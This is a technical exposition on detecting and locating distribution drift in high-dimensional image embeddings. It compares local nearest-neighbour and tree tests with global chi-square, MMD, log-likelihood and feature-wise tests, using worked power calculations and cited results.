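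These results describe what happens as the number of tests grows without limit, and they can be too optimistic for small batches. In the 20-group example, the formulas put the boundary for Benjamini–Hochberg at 1.4 standard deviations, but the procedure finds fewer than one in five of the affected groups, which are at 2. Very weak signals may also need unrealistic amounts of data. In one of Donoho and Jin's calculations, a signal above the detection boundary would still be hard to detect with ten billion tests. The formulas work better for locating strong signals in large studies. For a genetic study of a million locations, Gao found that a more precise calculation raised the number of people needed by only 7%.

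The theory also suggests that a larger reference sample would improve local tests. Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, study the case closest to drift monitoring, in which two samples are sorted into many categories and a few categories become slightly more or less common. They run an exact binomial test on each category, as in the 20-group example, and combine the p-values by higher criticism. When every category has plenty of items, the squared size of a detectable change must be twice what it would be if the original frequencies were known exactly, because the reference sample adds noise. A monitor with a long, stable history could reduce this noise by using a much larger reference window, even if it has few new images.

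Arias-Castro, Candès and Durand (2010), in *Detection of an anomalous cluster in a network*, suggest making use of the gap between detecting a signal and locating it. A sensor network could use few resources until it detects a signal, then switch to more intensive measurements to locate it. Similarly, a factory could take more photographs after a batch-wide alarm instead of trying to find the affected parts in the photographs that triggered it.

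### When the drift is in one group

Local tests do much better if the drift is concentrated. Suppose one of the 20 groups consists of 25 new images of steel screws, another consists of 25 old images of brass screws, and the other 18 are balanced. Only 25 images are out of place relative to an even split, compared with 40 when eight groups were tilted. But each of the two groups has a p-value of 0.00000006, so the monitor always flags both.

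The monitor can flag a group even if some of its images aren't new. With the same Bonferroni threshold, it flags a group of 25 images 42% of the time when 80% of them are new, and 90% of the time when 90% are new. The operator also learns which images to look at, which isn't possible with a test on the whole batch. Even for detection alone, looking only at the most extreme group can be enough. Donoho and Jin show that this works as well as higher criticism, in the limit, when changes are very rare (β of at least 0.75).

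Instead of fixing its groups in advance, the monitor can use a scan statistic, which considers many overlapping groups of different sizes. It adds up the scores in each group, divides by the square root of the group's size, and reports the largest result. Arias-Castro and colleagues study this method for a single cluster of k unusual points among m. If the cluster is compact, the scan can detect it once its combined signal exceeds about √(2 ln(m/k)) standard deviations, which is 2.4 for 25 images out of 500. A group of 25 new images has a combined signal of 5, well above this threshold, while a group that is 70% new has a signal of 2, below it.

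Searching many places reduces power only slightly, because the threshold grows with the logarithm of m/k. For compact clusters, not knowing the exact shape causes almost no further loss. Long, thin clusters are harder to detect, since there are many more shapes to try.

The gap between detecting and locating can also shrink when the changed items are next to each other. *Detection and Recovery of Hidden Submatrices* (2023) studies large tables of random numbers that may contain a hidden block with unusual values. If the block occupies consecutive rows and columns, detecting it is easier than locating it exactly. But under a weaker standard for locating it, the two tasks become equally hard as the table grows. Finding most of the affected photographs may therefore not take much more data than detecting that some have changed.

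This may not hold when the changed rows and columns are scattered. *Algorithmic Contiguity from Low-Degree Heuristic II* (2026) gives evidence that fast algorithms can detect some scattered blocks but not recover them. For some of these blocks, the data contain enough information for recovery, but the best known methods take impractically long.

A local test therefore depends on a grouping that keeps the drifted images together. If the 25 steel-screw images were spread evenly over five groups, each group would contain five of them and 20 unaffected images. About 60% of the images in each group would be new, and the monitor would flag the group less than 1% of the time.

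## Why are local tests worse in high dimensions?

In the examples so far, the monitor already had its groups of similar images. Normally it has to find them, which becomes harder as the number of dimensions grows because even an image's nearest neighbours become distant. A neighbourhood narrow enough to contain only similar images holds too few to test, and widening it to include enough images makes it hardly local.

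Suppose 500 points lie evenly spread in a square with sides of length 1. A smaller square needs sides of 0.22 to hold 25 of them on average. In ten dimensions, the smaller cube needs sides of 0.74, because 0.74^10 is about 0.05, the share of the points it must hold. In 384 dimensions, the size of the smallest DINOv2 embedding, it needs sides of 0.99, so its 25 points can differ from each other almost as much as any two points in the whole set. Using fewer neighbours hardly helps, because a cube that holds a single point on average still has sides of 0.54 in ten dimensions and 0.98 in 384.

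### Choosing the size of a neighbourhood

Kim and colleagues work out this trade-off for their test with nearest neighbours. The test estimates m(x), the probability that an image like x is new, by the share of new images among the k nearest neighbours of x. With n images in D dimensions, the expected squared error of this estimate is at most

1/(4k) + C(k/n)^(2/D),

where C depends on how quickly m changes and how densely the images lie around x.

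The first term is the variance. A single old-or-new label has a variance of at most 1/4, and averaging k labels divides this by k. With 25 neighbours, the variance is at most 0.01, so the standard deviation is at most 0.1.

The second term is the squared bias, the error that comes from including images that differ from x. Kim and colleagues assume that m is Lipschitz, meaning it changes by at most a fixed amount L per unit of distance. The k nearest neighbours lie within a distance of roughly (k/n)^(1/D) of x, so their average can be wrong by about L times that distance, and squaring this error gives the second term.

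A larger k lowers the variance and raises the bias. If we ignore the constants, the two terms balance when k = n^(2/(2+D)). For 500 images, the best k is about 22 in two dimensions and about 3 in ten. Three neighbours are too few to test, because even if all three are new, the coin-toss p-value is 0.25.

If the monitor used 25 neighbours in ten dimensions, the variance would stay at 0.01, but the bias term, again without its constant, would be 0.55, compared with 0.05 in two dimensions. When half of all images are new, the tilt can't exceed 0.5, so its square can't exceed 0.25, and an error bound of 0.55 guarantees nothing.

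At the best k, the squared error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/(2+D)), and the test can detect only tilts larger than the error. Halving the smallest detectable tilt therefore takes 2^(2+D) times as many images. That is 16 times in two dimensions and 4,096 times in ten, where a monitor with 500 images would need about two million.

### Why a better local test would not help

Kim and colleagues prove that no local test, whether or not it uses nearest neighbours, can improve on the rate n^(−2/(2+D)) when m is known only to be Lipschitz. Statisticians call such a rate minimax because it is the best achievable in the worst case.

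The rate is so slow because a small tilt may affect only a tiny region. Suppose the 500 images are spread evenly through the cube and m changes by at most 1 per unit of distance. If m is 0.2 above the overall share at one point, it can fall back to the overall share within a distance of 0.2 in every direction. In two dimensions, about 63 of the 500 images lie within that distance. In ten dimensions, the expected number is 0.00013, and it would take nearly four million images to raise it to one.

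The number of images in the affected region is proportional to n × tilt^D. The signal is this number times the squared tilt, so it is proportional to n × tilt^(D+2). If the tilt halves, n has to grow by a factor of 2^(D+2) to keep the signal the same.

Landa and colleagues define the signal this way, and D does not appear in their guarantees. The guarantees cover only the images the monitor has observed, not the whole space, and don't assume smoothness. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the guarantees apply to the average tilt of a neighbourhood. In many dimensions, a neighbourhood with enough images to test may have almost no average tilt.

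The worst case doesn't arise if the steel-screw images form a tight cluster far from everything else, because m is then constant inside the cluster and their nearest neighbours are other steel-screw images, however many dimensions there are. Local tests have the most trouble when the affected images blend into their surroundings, or when the images that disappear closely resemble those that replace them. In Hinder and colleagues' tench experiment, for example, a neighbourhood wide enough to include fish facing both ways would look unaffected.

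### How much easier is detection?

Even with fixed groups, locating a change takes more data than detecting it. In a simulated stream from *Asymptotic Divergence-Based Monitoring for Data Drift in Production AI Systems* (2026), two of five categories drift. With 500 items in each window, the test clearly detects the drift, but the method identifies exactly the right two categories only 61% of the time. This rises to 83% with 1,000 items and 98% with 5,000.

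The gap between local and global tests widens as the number of dimensions, D, grows. Arias-Castro, Pelletier and Saligrama (2016), in *Remember the Curse of Dimensionality*, calculate how small a change a global test can detect. They measure change by the L² distance, the square root of the total squared difference between the old and new densities over the whole space. The smallest detectable distance shrinks in proportion to n^(−2s/(4s+D)), where n is now the number of images in each window and s describes how smooth the densities are. For Lipschitz densities s is 1, so halving the smallest detectable distance takes 2^((4+D)/2) times as many images. In ten dimensions that is 128 times as many, compared with 4,096 for a local test.

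The comparison is rough because one rate concerns the tilt at a single point and the other a difference over the whole space, but the smoothness assumptions match fairly well. Kim and colleagues show that if both densities are Lipschitz and stay above some positive minimum, then m is Lipschitz too. With D = 0, both formulas give a factor of 4, the usual increase in sample size needed to halve the detectable difference in a fixed group. Each extra dimension then doubles the required increase for a local test but multiplies it by only about 1.4 for a global one.

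A simple chi-square test over equal boxes achieves the global rate, and its advantage over local tests comes from combining weak evidence across boxes. With 250 images in each window and ten dimensions, Arias-Castro and colleagues' formula divides each coordinate into two intervals, which makes 1,024 boxes for 500 images. Most boxes contain one image or none, so testing them separately would be pointless. But if the images are evenly spread, about 120 pairs of images share a box. The chi-square statistic effectively compares the number of pairs from the same window with the number of mixed pairs. Under drift, there tend to be more pairs from the same window, and the 120 pairs together can provide evidence of this even though each pair provides little.

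Using the whole batch doesn't guarantee this advantage. Kim and colleagues also have a global test, which averages (m(x) − π₁)² over the images, but they prove only the slower rate for it when it uses nearest neighbours. They leave open how close such tests can come to the best possible rate.

Global tests can also miss a change because no image falls where it happened. In ten dimensions, the region where every coordinate lies in the middle half of its range makes up only 1/1,024 of the cube. If the two densities differ only in that region and the images are evenly spread, there is a 61% chance that none of the 500 images falls there.

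### Boxes in 384 dimensions

The kdq-tree, which divides the space into boxes instead of looking for nearest neighbours, runs out of images before it can use most of the coordinates. Each cut splits a box along one coordinate, and if the images are evenly spread, each new box holds about half as many.

Suppose the tree receives 500 embeddings of 384 numbers each, 250 of them from the reference window. The first cut divides the reference images into boxes of about 125, and the second into boxes of about 62. The default rule then stops the tree, because each box has fewer than 100 reference images. The tree has used two of the 384 coordinates. If it continued until each box held about one reference image, it would use eight, because eight rounds of cuts produce 2^8, or 256, boxes.

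The numbers in an embedding have no meaningful order, so these eight coordinates are an arbitrary choice. If drift affected one coordinate at random, the chance that the tree had cut along it would be 8/384, or about 2%. If the change were spread equally over all 384 coordinates, each would move by only about a twentieth of the total distance, since √384 is about 20. Real embeddings aren't evenly spread, and some branches of the tree may go deeper. But a branch goes deeper when a cut leaves nearly all its images on one side, and such a cut provides little information about them.

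### Distances that are all alike

High dimensions also make it harder to tell which neighbours are nearest. The distance between two points adds up their differences in every coordinate. If the coordinates vary independently, large and small differences tend to average out, so all pairs end up about equally far apart, an effect called distance concentration.

Suppose every coordinate follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. In two dimensions, the distance between two random points averages 1.8, with a standard deviation of 0.9. In 300 dimensions it averages 24.5, with a standard deviation of about 1. *Prediction hubs are context-informed frequent tokens in LLMs* (2025) illustrates the same effect with points in 300 dimensions, where most pairs are about 25 apart and none are closer than 20. With distances this similar, a little noise is likely to change which point is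 a given point's nearest neighbour. A few points, called hubs, also become the nearest neighbours of many others without being meaningfully close to them. In a local test, the time label of one hub would count in many neighbourhoods.

Concentration can even reverse a local test's result. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the old points have a variance of 1 in every coordinate, the new points have a variance of 1.2, and the means differ by 0.2 in every coordinate. In 384 dimensions, two old points would typically be 27.7 apart, an old and a new point 29.3, and two new points 30.4. Both old and new points would therefore typically be closer to old points than to new ones. If there were 250 of each, about nine in ten of a new point's 25 nearest neighbours would be old. The test would indicate that points like this one had become rarer, when they had just appeared.

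How far this applies to real images is less clear. *High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) finds the same pattern of concentration in normal, uniform, heavy-tailed and sparse data, and describes it as an intrinsic property of high-dimensional geometry. But *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality* (Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues, 2025) starts from the observation that similarity search over high-dimensional embeddings works well in practice.

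The earlier theorems they build on explain how both can be true. The outcome depends on the relative variance, which is the variance of the distances divided by the square of their average. In the example with normal coordinates, it falls from 0.27 in two dimensions to 0.0017 in 300. If it tends to zero as dimensions are added, the nearest and farthest points become equally distant. If it doesn't, some contrast remains if there are enough points. Embeddings that form distinct clusters can keep this contrast, because distances within a cluster stay much smaller than distances between clusters. A search engine only has to find the right cluster, but a local test may have to find differences inside one, where the distances can still be nearly equal.

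### Intrinsic dimension

The numbers for 384 dimensions overstate the difficulty if the data vary in only a few directions. The number of these directions is called the intrinsic dimension. Kim and colleagues' artificial pictures of a straight edge have 256 pixels each, but their intrinsic dimension is 2. Kim and colleagues prove that the nearest-neighbour test then follows the rate for two dimensions. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove the equivalent for the global chi-square test if the old and new images vary along the same surface.

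The test gets the full benefit only if k suits the intrinsic dimension, which the operator doesn't know. Kim and colleagues suggest running the test once for every possible dimension from 1 to D, each time at a level of 0.05/D. In theory this doesn't worsen the rate, but they warn that it may be too cautious in practice. With 384 coordinates, the level would be 0.00013, and by the coin-toss calculation the monitor could never flag a group of fewer than 14 images.

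Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension from the distances between neighbours. In d dimensions, the number of points within a given distance grows as that distance to the power d, so in high dimensions most neighbours lie near the outer edge of a neighbourhood. If T_j is the distance from an image to its jth nearest neighbour, the estimate at that image is

1 / [average of ln(T_k/T_j) for j = 1, …, k − 1].

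Neighbours at distances 5, 8 and 10 give an estimate of about 2, and neighbours at distances 8, 9 and 10 give about 6.

Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, applied this method to standard image collections, combining the estimates from many images. They first checked it on artificial dog photographs from an image generator with only ten inputs free to vary, and the estimates were close to 10. For real images, the estimate depended on the number of neighbours. With 3 to 20 neighbours, it ranged from 7 to 13 for MNIST (handwritten digits), from 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and from 26 to 43 for ImageNet, whose images have 150,528 numbers each. The estimate also depends on the method. *Adaptive Approximation and Generalization of Deep Neural Network with Intrinsic Dimensionality* (2019) reports values of 13 and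 29 for MNIST from two different estimators.

Embeddings also vary in far fewer directions than they have coordinates. *Adjustment for Confounding using Pre-Trained Representations* (2025) used networks that represent each of 3,769 chest X-rays with 1,024 numbers. Three estimators gave different values for the intrinsic dimension, all much lower than 1,024. *Multi-modal contrastive learning adapts to intrinsic dimensions of shared latent variables* (2025) trained a small network to match photographs with their labels, and estimated that the image embeddings had a dimension of about 8. A longer embedding isn't necessarily worse. *Measuring the Intrinsic Dimension of Earth Representations* (2025) found that the estimated dimension of a satellite image encoder's embeddings stayed stable as the number of coordinates increased.

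The table applies the earlier formulas to some of these estimates, again ignoring constants. The second column gives the side length of a cube that holds 25 of 500 evenly spread images, as a fraction of the full range. The last two columns show how many times more images a test needs to detect a change half as large.

| Intrinsic dimension | Side of the cube | Best k for 500 images | Local test | Global test |
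|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 (the photograph embeddings) | 69% | 3.5 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 13 (highest for MNIST in Pope and colleagues) | 79% | 2.3 | 32,768 | 362 |
| 26 (highest for CIFAR-10) | 89% | 1.6 | 268 million | 32,768 |
| 43 (highest for ImageNet) | 93% | 1.3 | 35 trillion | 12 million |

Low intrinsic dimension therefore helps a great deal, but the estimates for ordinary photographs are still too high for local tests on a few hundred images, at least in the worst case. Local tests may work better for a factory camera that photographs one kind of part, because its images probably vary in fewer ways than those in ImageNet. However, a noisy camera could raise the intrinsic dimension of its images, as Pope and colleagues do deliberately by using random noise.

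### Local tests on a shifted square

*One or two things we know about concept drift* compared three localization methods on a problem much simpler than images. The data are points spread evenly over a unit square, and drift moves the square a short way along its diagonal. Points in the overlap between the old and new squares count as unaffected, and all others as drifted. The researchers varied the number of points and the size of the shift, and added coordinates of pure noise. They also rotated the data by varying amounts, which spreads the shift over many coordinates. They told each method when the drift happened.

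The kdq-tree scored only slightly better than chance in every setting. LDD-DIS, which compares each point with its nearest neighbours, rarely reached a ROC-AUC of 0.6, and its results varied widely. Model-based localization with a random forest did best, but only when the drift lay along single coordinates. Rotating the data halfway sharply reduced its performance, and further rotation made little difference.

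The problem is hard partly because the neighbourhoods are so large. A typical setting had 250 points, five dimensions and a shift of 0.05. If both coordinates of the square move by that amount, about a tenth of the points are drifted, and they lie in strips 0.05 wide along the edges. One strip contains only old points. Without the noise coordinates, a square neighbourhood along that edge still has to be about 0.33 wide to hold 25 points. Most of it lies in the overlap, so only about 54% of its points are old. With three noise coordinates, the neighbourhood is 0.64 wide and the share of old points falls to 52%. A test on 25 points can't distinguish either share from an even split.

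High dimension only partly explains the poor scores, since the strips are too narrow for these neighbourhoods even in two dimensions. The experiment also uses a single artificial dataset. Its noise coordinates are all independent, so each one adds a full dimension, whereas the coordinates of an image embedding overlap heavily. Still, the experiment shows that local methods can fail with far fewer than 384 coordinates.

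The forest's results fit the theory better. A forest uses the time labels to choose its cuts, so it can ignore the noise coordinates and cut close to the edge of a strip. Kim and colleagues cite a result for one type of random forest in which the error depends on the number of relevant coordinates, not the total. If two of the ten coordinates are relevant, the result implies that halving the detectable tilt takes about 52 times as many images, compared with 4,096 times for nearest neighbours. If a rotation makes all ten relevant, the forest's multiple rises to about 1.5 million, so its guarantee is worse than that of nearest neighbours.

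## Do tests on the whole batch escape the problem?

A test on the whole batch doesn't divide the images into groups, so it avoids the power lost by testing many small samples. It still loses power as the number of dimensions grows. It combines weak evidence from all the images, but it also adds up the noise from every direction in which images vary, and a small change may lie in only one of those directions.

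### A small shift in 384 dimensions

Suppose a monitor compares 250 old embeddings with 250 new ones. Each has 384 independent, normally distributed coordinates with a standard deviation of 1. Drift moves all the new embeddings by 0.2 in the same direction.

If the operator knows the direction of the drift, the monitor needs only each embedding's position along that direction. The difference between the two window averages has a standard deviation of √(2/250), or 0.089, so the shift is 2.24 standard deviations from zero. A one-sided test at the 0.05 level raises an alarm above 1.64 standard deviations and has 72% power. If the operator knows the line but not which way the drift goes along it, the test has to be two-sided, and its power falls to 61%.

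The power comes from averaging all 500 images. Someone who knew the direction and used it to guess whether a single image was old or new would be right only 54% of the time.

If the direction is unknown, the monitor can compare the averages in all 384 coordinates. It divides each difference by 0.089, squares it and sums the results, which is another form of chi-square test. Without drift, each term averages 1, so the total averages 384, with a standard deviation of 27.7. The test raises an alarm above 431. The shift adds only 5 to the average total, whatever its direction, so the signal is 5/27.7, or 0.18. The power is 7%, barely above the 5% false-alarm rate.

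The images contain the same information in both cases, but the second test does worse because it includes noise from 383 directions in which nothing changed. To reach 72% power again, it would need about 3,300 images in each window.

Ramdas, Reddi and colleagues (2015), in *Adaptivity and Computation-Statistics Tradeoffs*, prove that a better test can't solve this. When the coordinates are independent and equally variable, no test can guarantee more power against a shift of a given length in an unknown direction, in the limit of many dimensions. For weak shifts, they give the signal as

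nΨ²/√(8d),

where n is the number of images in each window, d is the number of dimensions and Ψ is the length of the shift in standard deviations. With n = 250, Ψ = 0.2 and d = 384, this is 0.18 again. Four times as many dimensions would halve the signal, and the monitor would need twice as many images to restore it. This is much milder than the minimax rates for local tests, partly because a shift that is the same for every image is a very simple kind of change.

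### Fair alternatives and the kernel test

One of the most widely used global tests for drift is based on maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). It uses a formula called a kernel to give each pair of images a similarity between 0 and 1. The Gaussian kernel gives two images at distance r a similarity of exp(−r²/(2γ²)), where the bandwidth γ determines how quickly similarity falls with distance. MMD² is the average similarity of two old images, plus the average similarity of two new images, minus twice the average similarity of an old image and a new one. With this kernel, MMD² is zero only if the two distributions are identical, so with enough images the test can detect any change. A permutation test sets the threshold for declaring drift.

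*On the Decreasing Power of Kernel and Distance based Nonparametric Hypothesis Tests* (Reddi, Ramdas and colleagues, 2014) disputes a common belief that such tests work well in high dimensions. The belief rested partly on a theorem that the error in estimating MMD² is at most proportional to 1/√n, regardless of dimension. But a small error doesn't guarantee high power, because MMD² itself may become even smaller.

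To measure the effect of dimension alone, we have to keep the size of the change fixed as we add dimensions. Reddi and colleagues propose holding the Kullback–Leibler divergence fixed, and call such comparisons "fair alternatives". The divergence measures how much evidence each image would provide to someone who knew both distributions exactly. For two normal distributions with variance σ² in every direction, it equals ‖Δ‖²/(2σ²), where ‖Δ‖ is the distance between their averages. A shift of 0.2 with σ = 1 therefore has a divergence of 0.02 in any number of dimensions.

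For these distributions and a small shift,

MMD² ≈ ‖Δ‖² / (γ²(1 + 2σ²/γ²)^(d/2 + 1)).

The usual choice of bandwidth is the median distance between images, which is proportional to σ√d in high dimensions. Setting γ² = σ²d turns part of the formula into (1 + 2/d)^(d/2), which approaches the constant e, about 2.72. The result is

MMD² ≈ ‖Δ‖² / (σ²(d + 2)e).

If the divergence stays fixed as the dimension d grows, MMD² therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/d. For the shift of 0.2, it falls from 0.0077 in one dimension to 0.000038 in 384 dimensions.

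This happens because the distances barely differ. In 384 dimensions, the squared distance averages 768 between two old embeddings and 768.04 between an old and a new one. Pairs at exactly those distances have similarities of 0.36788 and 0.36786, and the test has to detect this difference.

The random error of the estimate also shrinks, but only in proportion to 1/√d. In the example, its standard deviation is about 0.0002, more than five times MMD². The signal is 0.18, the same as for the chi-square test.

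Ramdas and colleagues, including everyone who wrote the earlier paper, take a more favourable view of the same arithmetic. They prove that if the bandwidth is well above the median distance, the kernel test has the same power against a shift in the average as a test designed only for such shifts. A monitor therefore loses no power by using MMD instead, and MMD can also detect other changes. Power still falls in high dimensions because the problem itself is harder.

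A poorly chosen bandwidth reduces power further. In Reddi and colleagues' simulations with normal data and a shift of one standard deviation along one coordinate, power fell with dimension for every bandwidth they tried, and the median distance gave the best results. When they used a Laplace kernel on data from the Laplace distribution, which has heavier tails, MMD² shrank exponentially with dimension at the median distance, and much larger bandwidths gave more power.

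The test also takes time, since 500 images form 124,750 pairs. Faster versions use only some of the pairs, and Ramdas and colleagues show that this reduces their power.

Real embeddings vary much more in some directions than in others. MMD uses plain distances, so noise in the most variable directions can hide a shift in a direction that normally hardly varies. Hotelling's test corrects for this by rescaling the data with an estimated covariance matrix, which records how much each coordinate varies and how each pair varies together. With 384 coordinates, the monitor would have to estimate 73,920 different entries from 500 images. Bai and Saranadasa proved in 1996 that the power of Hotelling's test falls to the false-alarm rate when the number of dimensions is nearly as large as the number of observations.

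### Monitoring the log-likelihood

Another approach reduces each image to a single number before comparing the windows. The monitor fits a model of the old distribution and calculates each image's log-likelihood, a measure of how typical the image is under that model. If new images have lower values on average, the distribution has probably changed. The method is convenient because any test for one-dimensional data can compare the values.

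Alippi, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) show in *Change Detection in Multivariate Datastreams* that this method also loses sensitivity as dimensions are added, an effect they call detectability loss. They measure the size of a change by sKL, the sum of the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the old and new distributions, taken in both directions. Their signal-to-noise ratio is the squared change in the average log-likelihood, divided by the sum of the log-likelihood's variances in the two windows.

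The proof takes two steps. First, if drift only shifts or rotates the distribution, the average log-likelihood can't fall by more than sKL. Second, for a normal distribution, the log-likelihood is a constant minus half the squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations. This squared distance is a sum of d independent terms with a variance of 2 each, so the log-likelihood has a variance of d/2. The ratio is therefore at most sKL² divided by d/2, or

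2 · sKL²/d.

The bound covers all shifts and rotations of a normal distribution, whether they affect one coordinate or all of them. For a pure shift, the true ratio is about an eighth of the bound, because the average log-likelihood falls by half of sKL and both windows contribute variance.

Alippi and colleagues tested this on artificial, normally distributed data, doubling the number of dimensions from 1 up to 128. Each window held 500 points, and every change had an sKL of 1, which in one dimension is a shift of one standard deviation. They ran two tests at the 0.05 level, with 10,000 trials for each number of dimensions. One test compared only the averages of the log-likelihoods, and the other also compared their spread. The power of both fell substantially as dimensions were added, even when the tests used the exact old distribution. It fell further when they used an estimate of that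 distribution, especially if the training set stayed at 100 points instead of growing with the number of dimensions.

If the distribution is known and only shifts, the formula implies that comparing averages has a power of nearly 100% in one dimension, 62% in 32 and 25% in 128. These figures are for a shift one standard deviation long and windows twice as large as in the example with 384 dimensions.

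The loss of power also appeared in real data, where the coordinates were neither normal nor independent. Alippi and colleagues used 11 laboratory measurements of white wines and 50 measurements from a particle physics experiment, then introduced artificial changes of roughly constant size. Power had almost halved by about ten dimensions. Neither dataset contains images, but images typically have far more than ten dimensions.

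Log-likelihood is a particularly poor way to detect a small shift. It measures each image's distance from the old centre, and most of that distance is noise. The chi-square test removes most of the noise by averaging the images before it measures the distance. For the shift of 0.2 in 384 dimensions, the signal is 0.016 with log-likelihood and 0.18 with the chi-square test. If the number of dimensions quadruples, a log-likelihood monitor needs four times as many images to keep the same signal, while a chi-square or kernel test needs only twice as many. Detectability loss therefore comes partly from using log-likelihood and partly from not knowing the direction of the shift, which affects all of these tests.

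### One test for each feature

A monitor can avoid adding up noise from unchanged coordinates by testing each coordinate separately, usually with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This test compares the share of old images whose coordinate falls below a given value with the same share of new images, and takes the largest gap over all values. With 250 images in each window, a single coordinate shows a gap above 0.12 about 5% of the time when nothing has changed.

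With 384 features, a Bonferroni correction raises the threshold from 0.12 to 0.20. The average gap reaches 0.12 at a shift of 0.31 standard deviations and 0.20 at a shift of 0.50. Testing 384 features instead of one therefore makes the smallest detectable shift only about 1.6 times as large.

This works well if the drift affects a single feature. Suppose one coordinate shifts by 0.4 standard deviations and the others stay the same. A monitor that compares the averages in each coordinate separately, with a Bonferroni correction, detects the change 75% of the time, while the chi-square test over all coordinates detects it 18% of the time. (Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests have less power against a pure shift than tests of averages, but they can also detect changes in spread or shape.)

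If the same shift were spread equally over all 384 coordinates, each would move by only 0.02. The separate tests would detect the drift 7% of the time, and the chi-square test would still detect it 18% of the time. An embedding's coordinates may not correspond to properties that an inspector would recognize, so there is little reason to expect a change of supplier to affect just one of them.

Prior knowledge of which directions the drift might take helps more than combining tests. For the shift of 0.2, an operator who could name ten directions, one of them correct, would detect the drift along the correct one 28% of the time after Bonferroni correction. With 384 candidate directions, the detection rate falls to 6%.

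Testing features separately can miss a change completely. Suppose large parts are dark and small parts are bright before the drift, and the reverse is true afterwards. The distributions of size and brightness stay the same and only the correlation between the two changes, so no test of a single feature can detect the drift. In experiments with changes of this kind, *One or two things we know about concept drift* found that feature-wise Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests did little better than chance. Testing random combinations of features could help in principle, but the survey reports that it doesn't work well in practice.

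The monitor could also test the correlation between every pair of coordinates, which means 73,536 tests for 384 coordinates. After a Bonferroni correction, it would have a 50% chance of detecting a correlation that had risen from 0 to about 0.42.

The survey also tested detectors on artificial streams in which two features drifted and a growing number did not. Every detector became worse as features were added, and the feature-wise test declined especially fast. With MMD, the scores of drifting streams moved closer to those of stable ones. With the feature-wise test, the scores of drifting streams stayed the same, but stable streams increasingly resembled them because at least one of the many features was likely to differ by chance. The survey therefore advises against feature-wise tests when there are many features and false alarms are a serious problem. A Bonferroni correction limits those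 false alarms by raising the detection threshold, which also makes real drift harder to detect.

The best way to combine the features depends on how many have changed. Zhang and Feng (2026), in *High-Dimensional Two-Sample Inference via Marginal Likelihood-Ratio Rank Statistics*, calculate a score for each coordinate, then take both the maximum and the sum of the scores. The maximum is suited to a strong change in a few coordinates, and the sum is suited to a weak change in many. Since an operator rarely knows which to expect, they combine the p-values from the two tests by the Cauchy method, which turns each p-value into tan(π(0.5 − p)), averages the results and converts the average back. If the sum gives 0.6 and the maximum gives 0.01, the combined p-value is 0.02, so the monitor keeps most of the evidence from the better test. But each score still comes from a single coordinate, and Zhang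 and Feng's guarantees don't cover changes that affect only the correlations between coordinates.

### When extra dimensions help

More dimensions can make drift easier to detect. A brighter lamp affects every pixel, so each additional pixel adds evidence of the change. The table gives the power of the chi-square test for two kinds of shift, with 250 images in each window and independent coordinates.

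| Dimensions | Shift of 0.2 in one unknown direction | Shift of 0.05 in every coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 61% | 9% |
| 10 | 26% | 17% |
| 100 | 10% | 63% |
| 384 | 7% | 98% |

In the last column, the Kullback–Leibler divergence grows with the number of coordinates, from 0.00125 in one dimension to 0.48 in 384. By Reddi and colleagues' standard, the comparison is unfair because the problem gets easier as coordinates are added. They point out that simulations can make a test appear to improve or deteriorate with dimension, depending on how the divergence changes. Two 2012 papers on the kernel test used different kinds of shift, and neither justified its choice. Power fell only slowly when the shift affected every coordinate, but fast when it affected just one.

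Holding the divergence fixed isolates the effect of dimension, but in real drift the divergence may change as features are added. Additional features help an operator if they contain more information about the change. Detailed photographs, for example, help if they show more of the affected surface, but not if they only add detail to the background.

The last column also depends on the coordinates being independent, which pixels aren't. Suppose half of each pixel's variance comes from differences in lighting that make a whole photograph brighter or darker. Averaging over the pixels doesn't remove this shared variation, so even a one-sided test of average brightness would detect the shift of 0.05 only 20% of the time with 384 pixels, and more pixels would hardly raise that rate.

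Some guarantees for global tests apply only to widespread changes. *High-dimensional two-sample testing* (2026) proposes tests whose power approaches 100% as the number of dimensions grows and the sample size stays fixed. Its main theorem requires either the squared distance between the averages or the difference in total variance to grow in proportion to the number of dimensions. The 0.05 shift in every coordinate meets this condition, but the 0.2 shift in one direction doesn't.

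### Which changes can a kernel test detect?

MMD can detect any change if the number of dimensions is fixed and the number of images keeps growing. When both grow, whether it detects a change depends on how fast each grows. Yan and Zhang (2022), in *Kernel Two-Sample Tests in High Dimension*, analyze this using moments. The first moments are the averages of the coordinates, the second describe their variances and correlations, and the third describe features such as lopsidedness.

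The table summarizes their results for N images in total and p dimensions. Under their assumptions, if a change leaves everything in the last column the same, the test detects it no more often than it raises a false alarm when nothing has changed.

| N grows more slowly than | Value for p = 384 | What MMD mainly detects |
|---|---|---|
| √p | 20 | Averages and total variance |
| p^(3/2) | 7,500 | Averages, variances and correlations |
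| p^(7/2) | 1.1 billion | The first four moments |

These are growth rates, so the values in the middle column are only a rough guide. They suggest that a monitor with 500 embeddings of 384 numbers can detect changes in the averages and sometimes in the correlations, but hardly anything subtler. Camera noise that increases the variance of every pixel is among the easier changes to detect, because it affects the total variance.

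Correlations have to change on a large scale to be detected. When the average and total variance stay the same, the signal in Yan and Zhang's formula is proportional to the sum of the squared changes in all entries of the covariance matrix. If the correlation between two of the 384 coordinates went from 0.5 to −0.5, the signal with 250 images in each window would be about 0.01, far too small to detect. If all the coordinates started out uncorrelated, and each then had a correlation of 0.5 with the next, 0.25 with the one after that, and so on, the signal would be 1.4 and the power about 40%. In simulations of similar changes with 800 dimensions and 28 to 573 points in each window, the measured power agreed with the formula.

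The bandwidth matters more for these changes than for a shift in the average. In the second example, halving γ² would double the signal and raise the power to about 87%. Smaller bandwidths also gave more power in Yan and Zhang's simulations, in the range they tried, from the usual γ² down to a quarter of it. A very wide bandwidth lowers the power, because the kernel test becomes little more than a comparison of averages. *Finite-Sample Sensitivity of Kernel Metrics for Generative Evaluation* shows that as γ grows, the 2026 paper's formula for MMD² reduces to ‖Δ‖²/γ², and differences in covariance appear only in terms that shrink faster, in proportion to 1/γ⁴.

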